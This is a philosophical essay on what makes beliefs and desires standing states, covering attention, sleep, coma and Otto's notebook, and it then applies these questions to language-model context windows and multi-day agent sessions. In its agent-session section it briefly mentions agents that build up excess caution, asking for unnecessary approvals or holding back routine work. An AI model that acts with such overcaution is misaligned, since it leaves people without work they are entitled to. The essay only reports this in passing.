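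A brain scan could be good evidence about whether the birdwatcher remembers the bittern, without anyone interrupting her, but only after researchers had matched such scans with what people can do after real interruptions. In a passage of *Philosophical Investigations* quoted by Morelli (2024), someone who calls knowing the alphabet a state of the mind may be thinking of a state of an apparatus, perhaps the brain, that explains what the person does. There would then be two different criteria for the state, the structure of the apparatus and its effects. If a scan showed a trace that scientists expected to last, but everyone with such a trace went blank when someone tugged at their sleeve, we would conclude that the scientists were wrong about the trace, not that these people remembered the bittern. Morelli's paper, *A Wittgensteinian Perspective on Dispositions*, goes further and argues that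 the dispositions bound up with rule-governed human behaviour are abilities, not inner states or properties of a person.

It also matters which interruptions count. People usually stop attending to one thing by turning to another, but the stopping and the turning can do different kinds of damage. The man at the boiler loses his digits as soon as he stops muttering them, whatever he attends to next. If Smith fed the cat before dialling, she kept Jones's number after she stopped thinking about it and lost it only when other numbers arrived. The man's kind of loss is a better reason to deny that someone had a standing state, because a belief that lasts until something displaces it was present in the meantime, even though it was not at work. If a standing belief had to survive every possible distraction, hardly anyone would have one, since a severe enough shock can make people forget almost anything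 they have just learned.

### Attention and engagement

A state that meets the attention requirement may not meet the episode requirement, because it can still be at work after the person's attention has moved elsewhere. When the driver moved into the left lane while arguing with his passenger, his belief about the exit guided his driving the whole time. The argument that any state meeting the first requirement also meets the second depends on the assumption that a belief stops working when attention leaves it. Only then would a belief that remains while attention is elsewhere have to have outlasted the episode in which it arose.

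Sundström (2005), in *Wittgenstein, Consciousness, and the Mind*, describes a subtler case, in which a person comparing the colours of two objects attends to the colours, not to the fact that she is comparing them. Yet if someone asks what she is doing, she can answer at once, and may stay just as absorbed while she does. Some philosophers think she becomes aware of what she is doing only when she hears the question. Sundström replies that discovering it then would disturb her more than answering does, and that she seems to be reporting something she was aware of all along. If he is right, people can be aware of a fact without attending to it. Plausibly, her belief about what she is doing also helps to keep her at the task, even though she isn't attending to that belief.

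The argument can be repaired by requiring that the change of attention also take the state out of use. The birdwatcher's belief would have met this condition, since a belief about a bittern is no help in finding sandwiches. But the repaired argument depends entirely on the added condition. The fact that she would have stopped using her belief shows that it would have outlasted its episode, and the movement of her attention is only a sign that she would have stopped using it.

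If attention is described finely enough, the diner's belief about the price of the wine survived a change of attention before the telephone rang. She set the price aside while she added the desserts, so her attention moved from the wine to the desserts, and Wittgenstein speaks of attention turning away from *what is believed*. Her case seemed to show that a belief can outlast an episode without surviving a change of attention, but it shows this only if her attention counts as unchanged because it stayed on the bill.

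A different case avoids this problem. A woman deep in a telephone conversation goes down to her cellar, ducks under a low beam, and picks up a jar. The light fails, and on her way back she ducks again in the dark, still talking. She has attended only to the conversation. If her belief about the beam was idle while she reached for the jar, it outlasted its first episode of engagement, though her attention was never on it or turned away from it. If she would also have warned a visitor to mind his head, it is hard to maintain that she ducked from bodily memory and had no belief about the beam.

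A state can therefore meet either requirement without meeting the other, although a single interruption usually tests both. When the two give different results, the episode requirement is closer to what "standing" means, because it concerns whether a state is having an effect. Attention is useful mainly because it is easier to observe. A brother who sees his sister turn round can't also see whether a belief has stopped having any effect.

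### The time a distraction takes

A sudden flash can draw a person's attention in roughly a tenth of a second, and a deliberate shift takes perhaps three-tenths. A belief has actually survived such a shift only if it existed before the shift and still exists after it. The actual version of the requirement therefore implies a minimum duration, but one well under a second. The minimum would be shorter for a creature that could redirect its attention more quickly.

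Lasting longer does not help a state meet the requirement. Henry Molaison kept the number 584 in mind for many minutes but could not keep it through a change of subject. The birdwatcher's belief lasted two seconds and would probably have survived the search for the sandwiches. On the possible version, she could have had such a belief even if the sack had turned round after half a second, so this version sets no minimum time.

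Requiring a standing belief to survive at least an hour at the cinema, on the grounds that surviving a glance at a rucksack is too easy, is again a duration requirement. A film distracts a person no more completely in its second half than in its first ten minutes, so the extra time only adds more opportunity to forget. Anyone who proposes this requirement needs a reason for choosing an hour.

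## Surviving sleep and unconsciousness

People don't ordinarily think that a woman stops believing she lives in Mill Road when she falls asleep and starts again when she wakes. This is a puzzle for anyone who takes beliefs to be dispositions, because a sleeper doesn't seem ready to do any of the things that a believer is ready to do. While watching a film, the woman could still give her address if someone asked for it. In dreamless sleep, she wouldn't answer if her husband whispered the question, or show surprise if he held up a letter with the wrong address on it.

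Ryle discusses a similar case in *The Concept of Mind*, that of a sleeping man who knows French. He says this means, roughly, that the man responds suitably if someone speaks to him in French or shows him a French newspaper. But he adds that this is too precise, because nobody takes back the claim that the man knows French when he fails to respond because he is asleep, drunk or in a panic. This is a fair description of how people talk, but it doesn't explain why being asleep excuses a failure to respond when never having had a lesson doesn't.

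In *Generation of Animals*, Aristotle says that a sleeping geometer is further from doing geometry than one who is awake but idle, who is further from it than one working on a problem. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he says that people who are asleep, mad or drunk have knowledge in one sense and lack it in another. But in the *Physics* he says that someone who wakes or sobers up does not acquire his knowledge again, even though he could not use it before. So the sleeping geometer still knows geometry, but unlike the idle one he can't use that knowledge until he wakes.

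### Blocked, regained or stored

One explanation is that the sleeper's dispositions are all present but blocked. Philosophers call this masking, after Mark Johnston's example of a fragile glass with packing material inside that keeps it from breaking when someone drops it, though the glass is no less fragile. Masking differs from the finkish cases, in which a device removes the disposition at the moment of testing. Masking is also a problem for Lewis's definition, since the packed glass keeps the property that makes it fragile throughout and still doesn't break. On this explanation, the sleeper in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy who still wants a mango has a masked desire.

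Some experimental evidence supports masking. Kouider and colleagues (2014) had people sort spoken words into animals and objects by pressing a button with the left or right hand while they drifted off in a dark room. After they fell asleep they stopped pressing, but when they heard new words, their brains still prepared to move the correct hand. Something blocked the movement but not their knowledge of what the words meant. This was light sleep, however, and in 2016 the same researchers found no such preparation in deep sleep.

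The packing is separate from the glass, whereas sleep is a condition of the sleeper herself. Several philosophers have held that only something outside an object can mask its dispositions. Randolph Clarke argues in *Opposing Powers* (2010) that a mask can also be inside the object. If he is wrong, sleep can't be a mask, and we would need another account of how the sleeper's beliefs and desires survive.

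Perhaps the woman has no belief about her address while she sleeps, only a readiness to regain it when she wakes. A rubber band dipped in liquid nitrogen will snap if stretched. It has lost its elasticity and will regain it when it warms up. It would be odd to say that the frozen band is still elastic but blocked from stretching.

Frise offers a careful version of this idea alongside his case against stored representations, which rests on evidence that memory rebuilds most of its contents during recall. He allows that a person can still believe something in a derivative sense, which he calls D-believing. Someone D-believes a claim if she is disposed to believe it, is disposed to believe that she believed it before, and isn't disposed to think that her latest attitude to it was anything other than belief. The last two conditions exclude Alvin Goldman's case of a train passenger who has just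 woken from a nap and not yet opened his eyes. He is ready to form many beliefs about the fields outside, but they would strike him as new, unlike the woman's belief about Mill Road when she wakes.

The usual reply is that it is simpler to suppose the belief was there all along. Crowther and Soteriou (2017), in *Time in the Dream*, take it for granted that someone who falls asleep believing that Aristotle died in 322 BC doesn't need to acquire the belief again in the morning. Frise accepts that simplicity favours continuity, other things being equal, but thinks memory research shows that they are not equal. Even so, his view doesn't treat sleep as special. If, while asleep, the woman only D-believes that she lives in Mill Road, she also only D-believes it while she is watching the film.

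The remaining answer is that the sleeper keeps a stored representation, or at least a brain structure that does the same job. Suppose one sleeper believes that the spare key is under the mat and another believes that it is in the shed. Something in their brains must differ during the night, because they will look in different places in the morning. Waking affects both in much the same way, so it can't be what gives each sleeper their particular belief. This is good evidence that something specific to the belief lasts all night. It doesn't quite show that the belief itself does, because a thick rubber band and a thin one also differ while frozen, even though neither is elastic then.

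The choice between masking and regaining depends on how much of a belief's basis has to stay in place. Freezing changes what makes rubber stretch, which is the freedom of its long molecules to move. Sleep changes the woman's general readiness to respond but leaves her record of her address intact, so she is more like the packed glass than the frozen band. Someone who counts general alertness as part of the basis of every belief will disagree, but then has to say that she loses all her beliefs, including her belief that she has children, every night.

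### Anaesthesia and coma

Sleep is an easy case for the masking answer because a question can remove the mask. If the woman's husband asks for the address loudly enough, she wakes up and tells him. No question will wake a patient under a general anaesthetic until the drug wears off. But the drug, like sleep, acts on the patient's general responsiveness, and afterwards she knows her address without anyone telling her. Masking and storage therefore apply to her as they do to the sleeper. A defender of regaining can say that she is just further from regaining her beliefs than the sleeper is, as a colder rubber band takes longer to thaw.

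In some operations on the aorta, surgeons cool the patient to around 18°C and stop the circulation, often for twenty minutes or more, while the brain shows no electrical activity. Patients generally wake with their memories, so their beliefs didn't depend on continuous neural firing during those minutes. This favours storage in a physical structure and counts against any view on which a belief has to be actively maintained, as Molaison kept his number in mind by working on it.

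Coma covers very different conditions. A man in a coma after a drug overdose may wake within days, and his case is like that of the anaesthetised patient. In another man, an injury may have destroyed much of the cortex, including whatever recorded his address. On all three answers, his belief about where he lives has then gone. The case is harder when the cortex is largely intact but the brainstem can no longer rouse it. If the record is still there, the storage answer implies that the patient believes he lives in Mill Road and will go on believing it until he dies. The masking answer implies the same, although nobody can remove the mask. On the regaining answer, whether he still believes it depends on whether he can count as ready to regain a belief that doctors now have no way to restore.

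It can be hard to tell a blocked belief from an absent one. Monti and colleagues (2010) asked a man diagnosed as being in a vegetative state simple questions about his life, such as his father's name. They told him to imagine playing tennis for one answer and walking around his home for the other, and watched which areas of his brain became active. He answered five of the six questions correctly. His case shows that a person may keep ordinary beliefs for years while physically unable to express them, but not that beliefs survive unconsciousness, since he was almost certainly conscious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about someone who has recently become paralysed. A dispositionalist can add a condition, such as that the person would fetch an umbrella if the paralysis healed, but these conditions soon become unwieldy. The entry notes that many respectable claims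 in physics also hold only if all else is equal.

### Whether a sleeper has anything mental

Some philosophers accept that it is true to say a sleeper still has her belief, but doubt that anything mental makes it true.

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, John Searle asks what could make a completely unconscious person's states mental, given that only neurophysiological processes are going on in her brain. A belief has what he calls aspectual shape, meaning that it presents its object in one way and not another. A man can believe that the first train is late without believing that the 6.12 is late, even if they are the same train. No description of neurons includes that difference. Searle concludes that the unconscious belief consists in the brain's capacity to produce a conscious thought with the right aspectual shape, together with suitable behaviour. The belief need not already have that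 shape while the person is unconscious, just as a bottle of poison on a shelf need not be poisoning anyone. *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science* (1990) states this as a general rule, the Connection Principle, under which every unconscious state that is about something must be accessible in principle to consciousness.

On this account the sleeper has beliefs, and they are a matter of what her brain could do. This is a version of the storage answer, but what is stored counts as a belief only because of what it can produce. Searle also thinks that some disputes about unconscious states are only verbal. If someone falls asleep in pain and wakes in pain, we can say that the pain stopped and came back, or that it continued unconsciously, and the facts are the same either way. Hacker would object that sleep gives people respite from suffering, which is a good reason to prefer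 the first description. This reason does not apply to beliefs, since nobody gets a respite from believing that Paris is in France.

Galen Strawson goes further in *Mental Reality*. He imagines Louis, who is in a dreamless sleep. It is true of Louis that he believes water is wet, prefers black olives to green and intends to go to Paris next week. Yet on the view Strawson defends, there are strictly no mental phenomena in Louis at all. Strawson compares him to a compact disc on a shelf, which is a disc of a Beethoven quartet even though there is no music in the room. A machine could turn the disc's patterns into coloured lights instead of sound, so nothing in the disc by itself is musical. Likewise, someone could remove Louis's brain and connect it to such a machine to produce lights, so nothing in the brain by itself is about water.

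Strawson presents this as an intuition, not a proof, and says we needn't choose between it and its rivals. It depends on the assumption that anything truly mental must have its content intrinsically, which a functionalist will reject. A piece of metal is the key to a particular front door because of its relation to the lock, and it is still that key if someone could also use it to open a tin of paint. Similarly, if Louis's stored state is about water because of how he acquired it and how he would use it, the fact that his brain could be removed and used to run a light show doesn't change what the state is about.

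In another version of the case, someone keeps Louis asleep indefinitely but leaves everything else about him normal. Strawson says that Louis still has thousands of beliefs and preferences. So even Strawson doesn't think that Louis has them only if he will wake up.

Brie Gertler argues in *The Narrow Mind* that only occurrent states are mental without qualification. On her view, standing beliefs are mental in a derivative way, because they may become occurrent or influence states that are. Her main reason is that standing beliefs explain behavior only through occurrent states. A standing belief about where a museum is, for example, affects which way someone walks only if it gives rise to an occurrent belief. If the walker's standing states changed but all her occurrent states stayed the same, she would walk the same way. The standing belief is a cause of her walk, but that doesn't make it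 mental, since the pavement is a cause too.

The pavement is a poor comparison because it helps to explain how she could walk, but not why she set off for 53rd Street rather than 51st. It would have been there in either case. Her standing belief does explain her choice, because it is the reason one address came to mind and not the other. Gertler could answer that an upstream cause may be specific without being mental. That seems right, so whether to call the standing belief mental depends on what we want the word "mental" for, and Gertler wants it to mark out the self.

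If the self consists only of occurrent states, it is unclear what happens to it during dreamless sleep. Gertler replies to a broader version of this worry by comparing a person's occurrent states to cars from one factory. The cars belong together because the same factory made them, although the factory isn't one of the cars. We can extend the comparison to sleep, since a factory that closes overnight is still the same factory when it reopens, and tomorrow's cars will belong with today's. But most people would say that they themselves exist throughout the night, not just whatever will produce their occurrent states in the morning.

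None of these doubts supports a requirement that a standing state survive sleep. If Louis's belief that water is wet isn't truly mental while he sleeps, it isn't truly mental while he is awake and thinking about olives either. The argument applies to standing states in general, however long they last.

### Otto's notebook and Inga's memory

The best-known discussion of what a standing belief needs is in Clark and Chalmers (1998). *The extended mind* describes two people, Inga and Otto, who hear about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. She believed that it was on 53rd Street before she called it to mind. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and goes. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed that the museum was on 53rd Street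 before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga.

One objection is that Otto's access to the notebook comes and goes. He showers without it and can't read it in the dark. Clark and Chalmers answer that Inga's access to her memory also comes and goes, and that nobody says her belief disappears when she is asleep or drunk. What counts is that the information is easily available when she needs it. They identify four features that make Otto a clear case:

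1. When the notebook would be relevant, he rarely acts without consulting it.
2. He can get the information from it without difficulty.
3. He accepts what he finds there automatically.
4. He consciously accepted the information in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

They are unsure whether the fourth is necessary, since people may pick up some beliefs without ever consciously accepting them.

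The first feature sounds like a persistence requirement. Clark and Chalmers say they would be much less likely to credit Otto with a standing belief if he were consulting a guidebook just once. Gertler seems to read them this way too. She imagines someone secretly swapping Otto's notebook for an hour with a substitute that gives the museum's address as 51st Street. She says the substitute is there too briefly for its contents to be Otto's beliefs.

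But only Otto's reliance on the notebook has to be constant, not any entry in it. Suppose he has carried it for six years and writes down at noon that the café closes at two. At five past twelve that entry is as available to him as the museum's address, and he will rely on it just as readily, so there is no reason to make him wait before he counts as believing it. Inga's new beliefs don't need a waiting period either, because she has long had the memory that stores them.

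The swapped notebook also contains something that Otto never accepted, which may be the real reason 51st Street doesn't seem to be his belief. Suppose instead that he copies everything into a new notebook, throws the old one away, and loses the new one an hour later. It would be strange to say that he had no standing beliefs about its contents during that hour. Clark and Chalmers suggest in a note that one could read the constancy condition as purely dispositional. It would then require that Otto would consult the notebook if he needed it, not that he has been doing so for a long time.

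Availability is also relative to need. While Inga is asleep, she usually doesn't need the address of a museum. If a fire breaks out in the night, she needs to know where the extinguisher is, but she can't use what she knows until the smoke alarm wakes her. Clark and Chalmers can allow this because they require only that information be available in most situations where it would be useful. A long coma is a harder case for them. Suppose Inga is unconscious for a month, and Otto spends the same month awake in hospital with his notebook in a locked cupboard. It seems clearer that Inga keeps her belief than that Otto keeps his, although both lack access for the same time. One explanation is that he needs the information all month and can't get it, while she has no occasion to use it. Another is that her record is part of her and his is not, as critics of Clark and Chalmers have long argued.

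### Desires and the right to life

Whether standing desires survive unconsciousness can affect who has a right to life. In "Abortion and Infanticide" (1972), Michael Tooley argued that a right to something depends on being able to want it. On his view, a being has a serious right to life only if it can want to go on existing as a subject of experiences, which newborn babies can't. One objection is that sleeping adults don't seem to want anything either, and killing them is murder. Tooley therefore added that someone's right to a thing can be violated if he would want it now were he not temporarily unconscious, emotionally unbalanced, or conditioned to want its absence.

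The exception for unconsciousness requires only that the person would have the desire if he were awake, not that the desire last through the night. Even the regaining answer allows this. But the exception can look ad hoc. If wanting to live is what matters, it is fair to ask why it should be enough that the person would want to live under other conditions. Don Marquis (1989) used sleeping and unconscious people as evidence that desires aren't what makes killing wrong. He proposed instead that killing is wrong because it deprives the victim of a valuable future.

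David Boonin argues in *A Defense of Abortion* (2003) that a temporarily comatose adult still has dispositional desires, just as he still has beliefs. A fetus that has never had organised cortical activity has no desires, dispositional or occurrent. This is simpler than a list of exceptions, but it requires the desire itself to persist through the coma, so either the masking or the storage account must be right. If only a readiness to regain desires remains, Boonin has to explain why that matters more than a fetus's readiness to acquire them for the first time.

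A harder case for Boonin is a patient whose injury has erased all her memories and desires, leaving none stored or masked, but whose brain will heal so that in a year she can learn and want things again. Most people would still think it very wrong to kill her. Boonin could accept that her case differs from the sleeper's, or look for some other ground for her rights. Either way, the case is a problem for tying rights to desires, but it doesn't count against the claim that desires usually survive sleep.

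These cases also give a strong reason to reject the actual version of the sleep requirement, under which a standing desire must in fact survive a loss of consciousness. Suppose a man who has not cared for months whether he lives decides one evening that he wants to live, and someone kills him in his sleep that night. This version implies that he never had a standing desire to live, and that he lacked one only because he was murdered.

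### States that never meet a night

A woman at a passport office takes ticket 83 at two o'clock. She reads a magazine, chats with the man beside her, and gets up when 83 appears on the screen at half past three. By five she has forgotten the number. Her belief that her number was 83 lasted through several uses and many changes of attention. But she never slept while she had it, so it wasn't a standing belief under the version of the sleep requirement that says a belief must actually survive sleep.

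That is as hard to accept as it was for the bicycle repairer, whose memory of lunch would be gone by morning. The possible version gives a better result, because the woman at the passport office would probably still have known her number if she had dozed off at three and then woken. But it is not obvious why surviving sleep should be the test, since people are often more likely to forget something over a busy afternoon than over a night's sleep. Jenkins and Dallenbach (1924) had two students learn lists of ten nonsense syllables and tested them up to eight hours later. The students remembered more than half of the syllables after eight hours asleep, but only about a tenth after eight hours awake.

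Sleep takes away consciousness, so whatever persists through it can't be a conscious thought. The persistence of beliefs through sleep is therefore useful evidence that they are not conscious episodes. It is weaker evidence that a particular belief can remain idle, because the brain replays some recent experiences during sleep, and a memory may be more active then than it was during the day.

Some beliefs couldn't survive sleep, however good their owner's memory was. Crowther and Soteriou discuss someone who expects a telephone call at 6.05 and falls into a dreamless sleep at 6.00. At 6.05 he may still believe that the telephone rings at 6.05. Following Brian O'Shaughnessy, they doubt that he can believe that it is ringing *now*, because he isn't aware of the present moment. But someone who dozes off after lunch believing that it is now Sunday can keep that belief for half an hour, because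 this "now" covers a longer period. A cook who turns away from the stove to look for a spoon may still believe that the milk is about to boil over at this very moment. Sleep would end that belief because of what it is about. If he would grab the pan as soon as someone mentioned it, this seems a poor reason to deny that the belief was standing while he looked for the spoon.

The clearest objection to any sleep requirement would be a creature that never sleeps, and dolphins come close. They sleep with one half of the brain at a time, while the other half stays awake enough for them to surface and breathe. Jason Bruck (2013) played dolphins recordings of whistles from former tank-mates and from strangers. They responded more to the whistles of former tank-mates, in one case after more than twenty years apart. Whether or not dolphins have beliefs in the full human sense, that dolphin had kept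 a memory for two decades, mostly without using it. If half-sleep doesn't count as losing consciousness, the actual version implies that nothing a dolphin remembers is a standing state. It would be odd if the same memory did qualify in a seal, which can sleep with its whole brain on land.

A defender can appeal to the possible version and say that the dolphin would have kept its memory if it had lost consciousness completely. That is probably true of dolphins, but another creature might never sleep and have a memory that depends on constant brain activity, so that a minute's unconsciousness would erase it. Such a creature could meet a friend when it was young, think of other things for forty years, and greet him by name when he returned. Its memory of him would fail both versions of the sleep requirement, yet it would have known who he was throughout those forty years.

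## Language-model states confined to one conversation or working session

Much of what a language model learns from a user lasts only as long as one conversation. The model can say in any conversation that Paris is in France, because training has shaped its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to text. It also uses whatever is in its context window, the stretch of text it can take into account at once. If a user mentions that her dog's name is Biscuit, the model can use the name while her message remains in the window. The same model may be answering thousands of other people at that moment, and in those conversations it has no information about the dog.

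An in-context state is a belief-like or desire-like state that a model has because of what is in its context window. For example, the model may treat "Biscuit" as the name of a dog mentioned in the conversation, or aim to finish a translation the user asked for.

Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* how text in the window affects what a model writes. The model converts each token into a list of numbers and updates these numbers in many layers. In each layer, a calculation called attention, which is not attention in the psychological sense, combines information from other tokens, giving more weight to more relevant ones. The name "Biscuit" tends to carry a lot of weight when the model suggests an engraving for the dog's collar and very little when it explains a tax form.

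### Windows of a million tokens and sessions of several days

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has a context window of 1,050,000 tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a maximum of 922,000 tokens for input and 128,000 for output. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a window of one million tokens for that model, a rival released the same month. The versions that followed in November have windows of the same sizes, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* and TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*.

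By a common rule of thumb, a token is about three-quarters of an English word, so a million tokens is about 750,000 words. Reading that many words at 250 a minute would take 50 hours. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million tokens would be about 2,500 pages.

In an agent session, a model works continuously on a task, using tools such as a code editor and acting in steps. Vaughan's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* (2026) reports that in late 2025 OpenAI observed one of its models working on a single task for more than 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable*, the Fable 5 model of June 2026 can work for days at a time. In *57-hour GPT/Agent run helped solve a QUIC + Opus audio coordination algorithm*, a user of OpenAI's forum reports that an agent pursued one goal for 57 hours and 31 minutes. Anthropic's *Introducing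 Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and its sister model took 30 hours, in one or more sessions, to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

A session of several days can easily exceed the model's context window. Compaction replaces the earlier part of a full window with a shorter summary. At first, a separate program wrote and inserted the summary. The model had not been trained with such summaries and could lose track of very long tasks. OpenAI then trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to do the compaction itself. As Vaughan describes it, the model summarises what is essential when it nears its limit and continues from the summary in a fresh window, repeating this as needed. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that, in early testing, the model stayed coherent over billions of tokens in a single thread. A billion tokens would fill its window about 950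 times, though such totals may count the same text each time the model rereads it.

Developers can also give a model memory files that it writes in one session and can read in another. Anthropic found that such files improved Fable 5's play in the card game Slay the Spire three times as much as they improved an earlier model's.

### The party in Smallville

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *AI Wellbeing* that, on most theories, some of these systems have beliefs or desires, though one might doubt that any do, however long their states last. Their argument concerns language agents, which combine a language model with files that record observations, goals and plans.

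Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town from 2023. Each agent's program kept a "memory stream", a record in English sentences of what the agent observed. The program used the language model to rate the importance of these memories, pick out the relevant ones, and plan the agent's day. One agent started with the goal of giving a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what they would like to do there, and worked their answers into its plans.

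Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an agent believes something if its memory stream contains a sentence stating it, and desires something if the stream contains a sentence ascribing that desire to the agent. Such an agent meets the dispositionalist standard because it acts in ways that would bring the party about if its beliefs were true. Interpretationists hold that having beliefs and desires means behaving in ways that make sense in light of them. The agent meets this standard too, because the conversations are hard to explain without mentioning the party. Representationalists can cite the sentences in the memory stream, which are true or false and affect what the agent does in roughly the way common sense expects of beliefs and desires.

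Some theories give reasons to doubt that a language-model agent has beliefs or desires. On Schwitzgebel's account, an agent without conscious experience would be at most a borderline believer. On some theories of desire, wanting something involves being disposed to take pleasure in it. Psychofunctionalists may also object that the agent's internal organisation is too unlike a human's. But these objections would apply equally to an agent that had kept its states for a century. None of the theories that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss requires a belief or desire to last a minimum time.

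The memory stream shows clearly how an artificial system can have a state that isn't currently affecting what it does. While the agent chats about the weather, its program may leave the sentence about the party out of the text it sends to the model. The sentence then can't affect the reply, but it stays in the file and becomes available again when a neighbour mentions Valentine's Day.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are less confident about language models without such an architecture, because it is unclear whether they have "stable enough desires to count as agents". In 2024 Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein raised a similar doubt about belief. Millière and Buckner report that the pair found strong evidence that models have internal representations, but argued that the way models' outputs shift across prompts counts against their having stable belief-like states.

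These doubts are close to an objection about persistence, but they concern stability across prompts rather than duration. A model might give 1932 as the year a bridge opened when a user asks directly, and 1935 when she asks for a postcard about the bridge. Even if the two answers came a second apart, no single belief would account for both. The case resembles Schwitzgebel's half-forgotten telephone number, which he could recall with one prompt but not with another. The objection would not apply to a model that answered "1932" to every version of the question for ten minutes and then lost the information.

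Daniel Herrmann and Levinstein also don't include duration among their conditions for a belief-like representation in a language model. They say the representation should track the truth, be consistent with the model's other representations, guide what the model writes, and be detectable by the same method across different subjects. A state could meet all four conditions during a short chat.

The Smallville agent's desire for a party is stable largely because its program keeps giving the same goal back to the model. An instruction near the start of a context window can have much the same effect for as long as it stays there. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini wrote that models by themselves can't form memories or carry out long-term plans. Models now keep to a plan for days with the help of summaries and a few tools, so the difference between a model and a language agent is smaller than it was in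 Smallville.

### When a conversation counts as an episode

Someone who accepts that models have in-context states can still deny that these are standing states:

1. A standing state outlasts the episode in which it arose.
2. An in-context state ends when the conversation ends.
3. A conversation is one episode.
4. Therefore, in-context states are not standing states.

The argument works only if "episode" means the same thing in both places. If it means an episode of engagement, the first premise is the episode requirement, whose possible version is at least plausible. But then a conversation usually contains many episodes. For example, a user mentions that she is moving to Lisbon in March, then spends twenty minutes proofreading a cover letter with the model. When she later asks which coat to buy, the model recommends a light one because Lisbon is mild. The information about Lisbon affected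 the model's first reply and its coat advice, but probably not its comma corrections.

An in-context state can be idle even though the model computes each token from the whole window, because a sentence can be available to a calculation without affecting the result. A researcher could test this by running one of the corrections with and without the sentence about Lisbon. If the model made the same correction with the same probability both times, the sentence had no detectable effect on it. Millière and Buckner also describe experiments that erase one piece of information from a model's internal activity, leave the rest intact, and check whether its behaviour changes. If erasing the information about Lisbon changed the advice about coats but not the commas, that would be good evidence that the state had been idle during the proofreading.

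The way developers run these models also fits Bartlett's view that standing states are stable. To save computation, the system usually stores the numbers it computed for earlier text and reuses them for each new token. The numbers for the sentence about Lisbon therefore stay the same while the model works on the letter. A state may also count as the same one if the model rebuilds it from the text whenever it is needed.

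If "episode" means a whole conversation, then a conversation is trivially one episode, but the opening premise now says that a standing state must outlast the conversation in which it arose. That claim needs its own argument, and it is implausible for people. Suppose a man rings his bank and the clerk says her name is Priya. They discuss his mortgage for forty minutes, and he thanks her by name and forgets it as he hangs up. While they were discussing interest rates, he knew her name without using it. It would be odd to count this as a standing belief only if he still remembered her name just after the call ended.

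The remaining premise, that in-context states end with the conversation, is only roughly true. A user can close her laptop and return to the conversation a month later. Developers can also store a conversation and resume it, though Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* warns that resuming may fail if they have changed the earlier text.

An in-context state can also end before the conversation does. If the user writes that she is staying in Oslo after all, a competent model stops recommending light coats, even though the sentence about Lisbon is still in its window. To establish that a model still has an in-context state, we therefore have to look at what it is ready to do, not just at whether the relevant words are in its window.

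### Fifty-four hours and eight minutes

At nine on Monday morning, an engineer gives an agent a list of jobs for an online shop and tells it not to alter the customer database. The agent agrees, then redesigns the returns page, speeds up the search function and writes some tests. At three on Wednesday afternoon, it reaches a complaint that some customers get two copies of every newsletter. Deleting the duplicate records would be the quickest fix, but the agent changes the mailing program to skip repeated addresses and leaves the engineer a note about the duplicates.

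If the agent's aim of leaving the database alone lasted from the instruction to this choice, it lasted 54 hours, long enough to satisfy a duration requirement of a minute, an hour or two days. It meets the episode requirement if it was active on Monday morning, inactive while the agent redesigned the returns page, and active again on Wednesday. It meets the attention requirement because the agent turned to several unrelated jobs in between. Nobody paused the session, so the aim did not survive anything like sleep. But it could have survived a pause, since the system could have saved the text and resumed from it later.

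All this assumes that Monday's instruction explains Wednesday's choice. The agent might have left the records alone anyway, because of its training or because it had become cautious about everything. Anthropic advises developers on how to keep such caution from building up in agents that ask for unnecessary approvals or hold back routine work. To check, the engineer could copy the session as it stood just before the choice, then run 100 copies with the instruction and 100 with every trace of it removed. If the agent deleted records in 2 of the copies with the instruction and 70 of those without it, the instruction would account for most of its restraint.

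Copying also makes claims about possible survival easier to test than they were for the birdwatcher. The engineer can copy the session as it was one second after the instruction, give the copy an unrelated job, and then ask it to deal with the duplicates. By repeating this many times, she can estimate how likely the agent's aim at that moment was to survive, even if the original session ended immediately afterwards.

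Now suppose the session lasts ten minutes. The engineer gives the same instruction at 9:00. The agent corrects a spelling mistake on the returns page, resizes a photograph, and at 9:08 makes the same choice about the newsletter. At 9:10 the engineer closes and deletes the session.

In the shorter session, the aim fails a requirement that it last an hour. It still outlasted its first episode of engagement, because it had no bearing on the photograph, and it survived two changes of subject. It could also have survived a pause. If the engineer had gone to lunch at five past nine, the instruction would still have been in the window when she returned. The longer session shows that the aim could withstand more work and more text, which an engineer has good reason to value. But the agent was in the same condition while resizing the photograph as while redesigning the returns page, since each time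 it was doing something else and would have refused to delete a customer's record.

A still shorter exchange might contain no idle period. If the engineer forbids changes to the database and asks about the duplicates in the same message, the aim of leaving the database unchanged may be active throughout. The aim then fails the actual version of the episode requirement, though a copy of the session might show that it meets the possible version.

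A desire can also last through part of a session without being acted on. Anthropic reports that on long tasks Fable 5.2 sometimes stops early, lists what remains and offers to continue. If an engineer replies "yes" the next morning and the agent finishes the list, it is natural to say that it kept the aim overnight. The list would not show that it still had the aim if it had stopped because it no longer had any tendency to finish.

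### What longer windows change

A longer window bears most directly on the duration requirement, because it lets a state last through more work before compaction. But a window's size is measured in text, so how long it takes to fill depends on how quickly text is added. Artificial Analysis measured Fable 5.2's output at 103 tokens a second, a rate that would produce a million tokens in under three hours. A user who exchanged only 200 tokens a day with a model would take nearly three years to fill a window of 200,000. An agent session can therefore last for days partly because the agent spends much of its time waiting for tests and other programs to finish.

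Longer context windows add little to the case for meeting the attention requirement, because a state need only survive one real change of subject, which can happen within four short messages. A million-token window has room for thousands more changes, so it is a harder test of endurance if the state keeps its influence as the text accumulates. A state that fades halfway through gains nothing from the larger window, and researchers have measured how far models' beliefs shift over long contexts.

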